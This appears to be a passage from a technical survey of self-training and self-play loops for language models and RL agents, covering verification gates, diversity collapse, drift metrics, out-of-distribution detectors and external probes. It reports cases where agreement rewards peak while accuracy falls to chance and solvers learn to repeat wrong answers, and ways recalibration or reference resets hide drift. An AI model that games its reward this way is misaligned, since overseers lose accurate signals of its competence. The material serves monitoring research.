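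Programs in the small language can't be ambiguous, and there the solvers with the grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. So the loop needs tasks with definite answers, but not necessarily a gate, because the design of the language can also provide them. The gate is also an outside check, because it runs the programs. When the agreement reward succeeded, the gate had already removed the tasks most likely to mislead it.

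Surprisingly, among the ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, accuracy collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the real outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge fastest, whether or not they are correct. The proposer's reward may add to the problem, because it is highest when the solver is always wrong, and a solver rewarded for agreement then learns to repeat the wrong answer.

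The paradox needs more evidence. It is based on how quickly two runs fell to nearly zero, and in the small language the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 38 per cent compared with 18. The paper's explanation also fits poorly with its claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. With the gate on, a grounded proposer did no harm in either setting.

### How much a gate can leak

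Pu and colleagues next let a fixed share of the invalid tasks through, using the rewards that do not depend on the real output. When they let 5 per cent through, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test tasks fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 per cent when they let 20 per cent through, but it was 0.4 per cent when they let 40 per cent through.

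A developer who watched only a broader average over several kinds of task would have missed the loss of nearly all the skill that the loop was training. At a 40 per cent leak, that average was 32.9 per cent, slightly above its starting value, and it fell below that value only at a 70 per cent leak.

Loosening the gate later did not help either. One run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 per cent leak. Its accuracy at step 500 was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for a run that stayed strict. But a run with the same leak from the beginning had done almost as well as a strict one, so chance may account for part of the difference.

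Even with the strict gate, the solver stopped improving after about step 440. It learned quickly until about step 160, then more slowly from old tasks. By the end, less than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty for the solver.

### Fewer kinds of problem behind varied wording

A loop can also stall because valid tasks become too similar. Mishra sorted the problems from an R-Zero run into 128 topic clusters using a text-embedding model. The untrained model's problems covered 89 clusters, while R-Zero's covered 65. The effective number of clusters, which accounts for how unevenly the problems were spread, fell from about 31 to 13. The largest cluster held 951 problems, nearly all of them about finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

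R-Zero penalizes repetition using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, but it compares only problems in the same batch. Mishra argues that BLEU misses problems with the same meaning in different words. However, the polynomial problems in the paper share most of their wording, so BLEU could have caught them if R-Zero had compared problems across batches. Comparing only within a batch may therefore matter as much as BLEU's inability to recognize shared meaning.

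Dineen and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in a modified R-Zero loop and measured the loss of variety in each round. Nearly all of the loss came between the first and second of five rounds. The effective number of question types and a measure of how much a model could learn from the questions both levelled off at that point. The problems also became too easy, and at 8 billion parameters only 6.4 per cent of them ended up in the useful range of difficulty.

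Two other measures, Self-BLEU and a novelty rate, stayed flat throughout. Self-BLEU measures shared wording within a set of problems. The novelty rate is the share of problems whose meaning was far enough from that of every problem in earlier rounds. Since it is based on meaning, wording alone can't explain why it didn't detect the change. It measures distance from earlier problems, and the problems in a new round can become more alike without getting closer to earlier ones. A test for novelty against the full record therefore can't replace a measure of variety within the current round.

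Both studies then tried to restore variety. Mishra gave the proposer extra reward for problems in clusters it had recently underused. The number of active clusters rose to 107, and the solver's score on MATH-500 rose from 79.6 to 81.0 per cent. The reward and the measure of success used the same clusters, so the gain in coverage is less impressive than it looks.

Dineen and colleagues blocked a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, which kept the proposer from settling on fixed phrases. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver's average on six benchmarks rose from 39.4 to 43.8 per cent. The same setting lowered the smaller solver's average from 38.3 to 36.5, but blocking 15 per cent raised it to 39.3. The extra variety in the problems remained when another model removed the badly posed ones, so it did not come only from nonsense.

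### What to keep, what to admit and what to check against

Developers who run such a loop should keep the original human data and label everything else with the model that wrote it. If they can't train on all the human data, they should choose the part that best represents what the model must keep producing. One of Wei and colleagues' tests aimed to keep each of four classes of picture above 8 per cent of the output. When half of the training data was an even mix of real pictures, those classes ended up at 5.9 to 7.7 per cent. When only a third was real but the mix favoured those classes, they stayed at 8.4 to 11.3 per cent, at a slightly higher assumed cost.

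The loop should check that a task has a definite answer before admitting it. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present OPT-Zero, which does this for planning problems such as scheduling. Its proposer writes a problem in words, a mathematical version and code to solve it. A separate optimization program then tries to solve the mathematical version, and the proposer gets no reward if that version is invalid or has no best solution. However, the program can't check whether the words and the mathematics describe the same problem.

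If a strict gate leaves too few tasks, Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks rather than loosening the gate. Developers should also limit how many tasks of one kind they admit, and measure variety with a different tool from the one they use to set the limit.

An AI reviewer can replace an outside check if it is accurate enough, and Song and colleagues prove a bound that shows how accurate it must be. Suppose its acceptance probability for any output is within ε of the outside check's, and the outside check would accept at least a share z of the outputs. The total variation distance between the two sets of accepted data is then at most ε/z. With an error of one percentage point, this bound is 0.02 if the outside check would accept half of the outputs, but 0.5 if it would accept only 2 per cent. A reviewer that was good enough for easy tasks may therefore be unsafe for hard ones,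 and developers should test it again whenever the pass rate falls. If people do the checking, they should include some who have not spent months reading the model's output.

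## Monitoring drift and stating a claim about novelty

An AI reviewer that was accurate last month may be unreliable on what the model writes today. Developers have to track how much the model has changed to know when to retest the reviewer. The most convenient method is to compare each version with the one before it, but this can miss almost all of the cumulative change.

### Small steps that add up

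Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B and starts with an even split. Each update raises the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.01, where p is the probability of A. After 1,000 updates, the log-odds are 10 and the agent takes A 99.995 per cent of the time. The table gives KL divergences in nats, the unit that comes from natural logarithms:

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Any version with the one before it | At most 0.0000125 |
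| All 1,000 of those comparisons, added up | 0.0025 |
| Version 100 with the first | 0.11 |
| Final version with the first | 0.69 |

The total in the second row is so small because the divergence between neighbouring versions depends on the square of the step:

$$KL(P_{t+1}\,\|\,P_t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(0.01)^2$$

If the policy took twice as many steps of half the size, it would end in the same place but the total would halve. Checking more often therefore makes the drift look smaller. The sum of total variation distances does not shrink in this way. Here it is 0.49995, exactly the distance between the first and last versions. But it also grows when a policy moves back and forth with no net change.

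Comparing each version with a fixed reference solves the problem. If developers keep the first version and set an alarm at 0.1 nats, the alarm goes off at update 95. The order of the comparison also matters. In this example, KL(current ‖ first) can't exceed 0.69 and has reached 0.65 by update 500, so it barely changes as B falls from one choice in 150 to one in 22,000. Over the same updates, KL(first ‖ current) rises from 1.8 to 4.3. Developers who care about vanishing behaviour should log both.

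Moving references are still useful for dating a sudden change. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on quantum encryption links, uses both a fixed and a moving reference. Slow, harmless drift in the equipment makes comparison with the original measurements less sensitive, but comparison with recent measurements can miss an attack that builds up slowly enough, which only the fixed reference eventually detects. The length of the comparison window involves a similar choice. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review, short windows catch sudden changes better but may miss gradual ones.

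Many RL recipes for language models already log a KL divergence, because they penalize distance from a reference model. If the recipe replaces the reference during training, that figure no longer measures drift from the original model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to replace it in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They prove that a basic RL method with a fixed reference can drive the probability of the best answers close to zero while average reward rises, and that repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy mitigates this. But in *FABSVer* (2026), which trains models to solve and check mathematics problems, the logged divergence fell to about zero at each reset (steps 273, 546 and 819), even though the model had not returned to its starting point. Developers who use resets should keep a copy of the original model and measure the distance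 from that as well.

### How a detector scores an input

These divergences compare whole policies, but an out-of-distribution detector has to evaluate a single input or a short stretch of behaviour. Most detectors use one of three signals.

Some methods measure disagreement among sub-models that predict the same quantity. If four value estimates for a state are 9, 10, 10 and 11, their standard deviation is 0.7. If they are 2, 9, 12 and 17, the average is still 10 but the standard deviation is 5.4. Sub-models tend to agree where they had plenty of similar training data and disagree elsewhere, but they can also agree on a wrong answer.

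Other methods learn a model of the environment's dynamics, predict the next state from the current state and action, and use the prediction error as the score. This detects a change in the dynamics, such as a floor becoming slippery, but it can miss a state the agent has never visited if what happens there is easy to predict.

A density estimate gives the −log P score from the fixed-distribution definition, with P learned from stored states. This score detects unusual positions but can miss an ordinary-looking state that arrives at the wrong moment, such as a delayed camera image.

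Scores can also accumulate over time. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that dust on a robot's lens causes a series of related errors, each of which may be too small to notice. They add up the anomaly scores with a method called CUSUM, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write as

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here eₜ is the latest error, ν is its normal average and k is an allowance for noise. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.1 and the alarm level is 5. If the error rises to a steady 1.2, the total grows by 0.1 per step and the alarm goes off after 50 steps. If the error rises only to a steady 1.08, the alarm never goes off, so an allowance that is too large also hides slow drift.

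### The cost of disagreement in PPO

Bykovets and colleagues compared four ways of getting sub-models from a PPO agent. Their ensemble was four separate networks. Dropout switches off random units in one network, and dropconnect sets random weights to zero. Masksembles also switches off parts of one network, but it uses a small, fixed set of patterns whose overlap can be adjusted.

They tested each method on four simulated robots and four Atari games. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar state gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over the eight tasks, their results are:

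| Method | Reward, relative to an ordinary agent | AUROC, value disagreement | AUROC, policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 86% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dropout | 67% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Dropconnect | 57% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 19% | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Bykovets and colleagues attribute the results to a conflict between on-policy training and detection. On-policy training works best when a model learns from its own recent behaviour. Detection needs sub-models that differ, but the more they differ, the more each one learns from data that the others produced. The four networks in the ensemble shared all their data, which probably stopped them from learning well. Masksembles allows a compromise, and in a search over 190 settings per method and robot task, its best agents often performed nearly as well as ordinary ones.

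Some of the individual results behind the averages are strange. On a walking robot, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.97, but the agent earned only 4 per cent of the normal reward. Its behaviour varied so little that nearly anything else looked unusual, which is why a detection score means little without the agent's reward. On a four-legged robot, value disagreement under dropout had an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually scored familiar states as more unusual than unfamiliar ones.

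### Good rankings and late alarms

OOD-RL-Bench tests how well a detector separates normal from faulty behaviour and whether it raises its alarm in time. Mittag and colleagues trained one agent to land a simulated spacecraft and froze it. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of fault at step 166 of 500, with 20 runs for each. The table shows five of the detectors. The last column gives the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps.

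| Detector | AUROC | Average delay (maximum 334 steps) | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics-model error | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

The dynamics model had the best AUROC but one of the longest delays, because its alarm threshold was the highest error on held-out normal runs. A lower threshold would have shortened the delay but caused more false alarms. When a fault grew gradually over 200 steps, the model's AUROC was 0.869, but its average delay was 326 steps, so most alarms came at the very end of a run or never. Monitoring statistics of recent steps, such as averages and trends, raised the alarm after 81 steps on average.

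A detector can flag steps as unusual simply because they come late in a run. In fault-free landings, one detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories diverge, separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. When Mittag and colleagues compared faulty steps only with normal steps from the same point in a run, that detector's average score fell from 0.901 to 0.539. Developers of a learning agent face the same problem over training, since detector scores can rise simply because the agent has changed. They need fault-free runs of the same version for comparison. The benchmark does not test this case because it uses one frozen policy in one environment.

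### Harmless and unsafe novelty

Even a prompt and accurate alarm may be unrelated to danger. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a robot arm to pick up a box and move it. Under normal conditions, it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs and never dropped the box from a dangerous height. They then changed the box or its position in five ways. With a box 20 times heavier, the arm still succeeded in 82 runs but dropped the box from a dangerous height in 30.

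Three detectors distinguished disturbed steps from normal ones with an average AUROC of about 0.9. The researchers then set realistic thresholds from normal runs and checked whether each alarm came early enough that stopping the arm would prevent a drop. On average, the detectors caught only 52 to 65 per cent of the preventable drops, with false-positive rates of 81 to 85 per cent. Many disturbed runs ended safely, so an alarm could correctly detect a disturbance that wouldn't have led to a drop.

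The value of an alarm also depends on what the system does after it goes off. When the box was moving, there were 68 dangerous drops, and stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of them. A better fallback might have prevented more with the same detector. Developers who want a safety alarm therefore need to test the detector and fallback together and count accidents, because AUROC on disturbed inputs doesn't measure how many accidents the system prevents.

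### Retraining the detector on the agent's new data

Haider and colleagues recommend updating the agent and its detector continuously. Without updates, the detector will keep flagging useful behaviour that the agent has newly learned. But retraining also makes the detector treat the agent's latest behaviour as normal, including faults such as a wheel that was slipping while the new data was collected.

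Recalibration can hide drift. A common rule sets the detector's threshold so that 99 per cent of recent normal data scores below it. The alarm rate then returns to about 1 per cent after every update, however far the agent has moved, just as a KL divergence returns to zero when its reference is reset to the current distribution. The detector in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* has a statistical guarantee, but it too assumes that the calibration data are representative.

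Freezing the detector is not enough to solve the problem. In the two-action example, a density detector fitted to the first version gives both actions a score of 0.69. The final version's data will also score 0.69, because they contain only action A. B is missing from those data, but a detector that scores one input at a time cannot detect this. A detector fitted to the final version would give B a score of 10, but only if the agent happened to take it.

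Keeping both detectors is more informative:

| Old detector | Retrained detector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | The agent met this input then and still does |
| New | Familiar | The agent has started to go there, or the world changed before retraining |
| Familiar | New | The agent has stopped going there, like the right room at the fork |
| New | New | The world has changed recently, or the agent has reached a state for the first time |

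The cause is unclear in two of the rows. If the old policies and environments still exist, running both old and new policies in both old and new environments can identify it.

### External probes and how they wear out

None of these detectors measures whether the agent is still good at its task. Measuring that requires an external probe, meaning a fixed test, opponent or data set that the training loop neither produces nor changes. Scores from inside the loop cannot replace this probe. A self-play win rate can stay near 50 per cent while an agent collapses, and a reward for agreement among a model's own answers can reach its maximum while accuracy falls to chance, as *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports.

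A probe has to be large enough to detect the change that matters. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to RL for language models, Verma (2026) describes a test whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 examples to 500. For a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 with 500. The probe also has to stay the same. One tool-use benchmark that Verma discusses has added categories in each of its four versions, so a score reported without a version number may not be comparable with other scores.

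A probe becomes less reliable as developers reuse it, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose developers test 20 checkpoints on the same 500 problems and keep the best. If every checkpoint truly solves half of the problems and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 54 per cent on average. The extra 4 points are luck and would disappear on a fresh test. The problem is worse when developers use the failures to choose new training tasks or adjust the reward, because the agent then improves faster on the probe than on the work it represents.

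Developers can slow this down by using one probe for routine decisions, holding another back until release, and logging every time someone looks at the results. When a probe needs replacing, they should run the old and new ones on the same saved versions of the agent so the two series can be compared. The probe should also cover skills that the agent no longer practises, such as finding its way around the right-hand room at the fork.

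### Signals that come before a collapse

Probe results may arrive too late, so researchers have looked for earlier warning signs. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on text generated by earlier versions. On 2,000 fixed prompts, Zhang tracked anchor entropy (the average uncertainty of the model's predictions) and representation drift (how far its average internal activations move from one generation to the next). Zhang proposes that both shrink before ordinary measures of quality get worse.

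In all five runs on simple children's stories, a warning came before visible collapse, with a median lead of two generations. The warning came from anchor entropy or, in unclear cases, from one of the two signals. The main threshold was half the starting entropy. But Zhang counted a collapse as visible only once perplexity had risen permanently above five times its lowest value, which makes it easier for the warning to come first. The planned share of synthetic text also reached 100 per cent by generation 4, the median generation for the warning, so the result may depend on that schedule.

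A larger model, GPT-2, provides a harder test. Its starting entropy was 3.48, so the alarm should go off below 1.74:

| Generation | Entropy, unregulated | Perplexity, unregulated | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

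In the unregulated run, entropy crossed the alarm threshold at generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its best value. Under the five-times rule, collapse began only at generation 7, so this late alarm would count as three generations early. In the run with real text, entropy crossed the threshold at generation 2, but the model never collapsed and finished with a better perplexity than it started with. Entropy did begin to fall before perplexity rose, but it also falls in healthy training, so the alarm's usefulness depends largely on where the threshold is set.

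Zhang also used entropy to decide how much synthetic text to allow, which prevented collapse on the children's stories. However, a constant mix with the same average share of synthetic text reached a slightly better perplexity, 10.9 compared with 11.9. The benefit may have come from using less synthetic text rather than from monitoring entropy. The recovery tests are a better reason to act early. With very little real data, a model from generation 2 recovered to a perplexity of 64 and one from generation 8 only to 124, although these figures come from a single run.

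*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a stricter test of an alarm for language-model agents that earn rewards for accurate predictions. The alarm combines falling entropy, near-perfect prediction scores and episodes close to the maximum length. The researchers set its thresholds on four collapsed runs and froze them. The alarm gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps before three other collapses, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. This is promising, but three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate of only 37 per cent.

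Tests of such signals should report when the alarm went off. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), probes that read a Mistral model's internal activations detected 99 per cent of the cases in which it got stuck repeating itself, but more than half of the time they did so only after the repetition had begun.

### A form for claims about novelty

"We tested the agent out of distribution" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge the result. The form below has six fields, illustrated with a coding agent trained with RL to fix bugs in Python projects and rewarded for passing each project's tests. Its developers want to know how it performs when the tests take too long to run before it submits a fix. All the figures are invented.

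| Field | What to state | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The data or conditions that the input differs from | All 400,000 attempts in RL training, in every one of which the agent could run the tests |
| Component | The part of the system to which the input is new | The policy's RL training; the underlying model had read about slow tests in its original training text |
| Cause | What made the input new | Customers' projects differ from the training projects; the agent's own behaviour played no part |
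| Training version | The exact version and settings | Update 2,000, with the sampling temperature and time limit used in the test |
| Probe | The outside test, and who has used it | 500 bugs from 40 other projects, each tried with and without runnable tests; nobody has used them to train or select a version |
| Measured loss | The drop in performance, with its uncertainty | From 62 to 41 per cent of bugs fixed, a loss of 21 points, give or take 6 |

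The completed form gives a one-sentence claim: version 2,000's bug-fix rate is 21 percentage points lower when it cannot run the tests, which never happened in its RL training. For the version field, developers can borrow from Verma's template for analysing failed runs, which records the model revision, software versions, random seeds and a fingerprint of the evaluation script.

Measuring the same loss in the model from before RL would make the agent's loss easier to interpret. Suppose the earlier model fixes 38 per cent of the bugs with runnable tests and 33 per cent without, a loss of only 5 points. RL has then made the agent more dependent on running tests, but even without them the agent fixes more bugs than the earlier model, 41 per cent compared with 33. A customer who saw only the 21-point loss might go back to the earlier, worse model.

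The claim applies only to the version named in it. If the developers add projects with slow tests to the training data, the situation will be in distribution for version 2,500, and they will have used the 500 bugs to make a training decision. To make the next claim, they will need a new reference and bugs from projects they have not yet tested.
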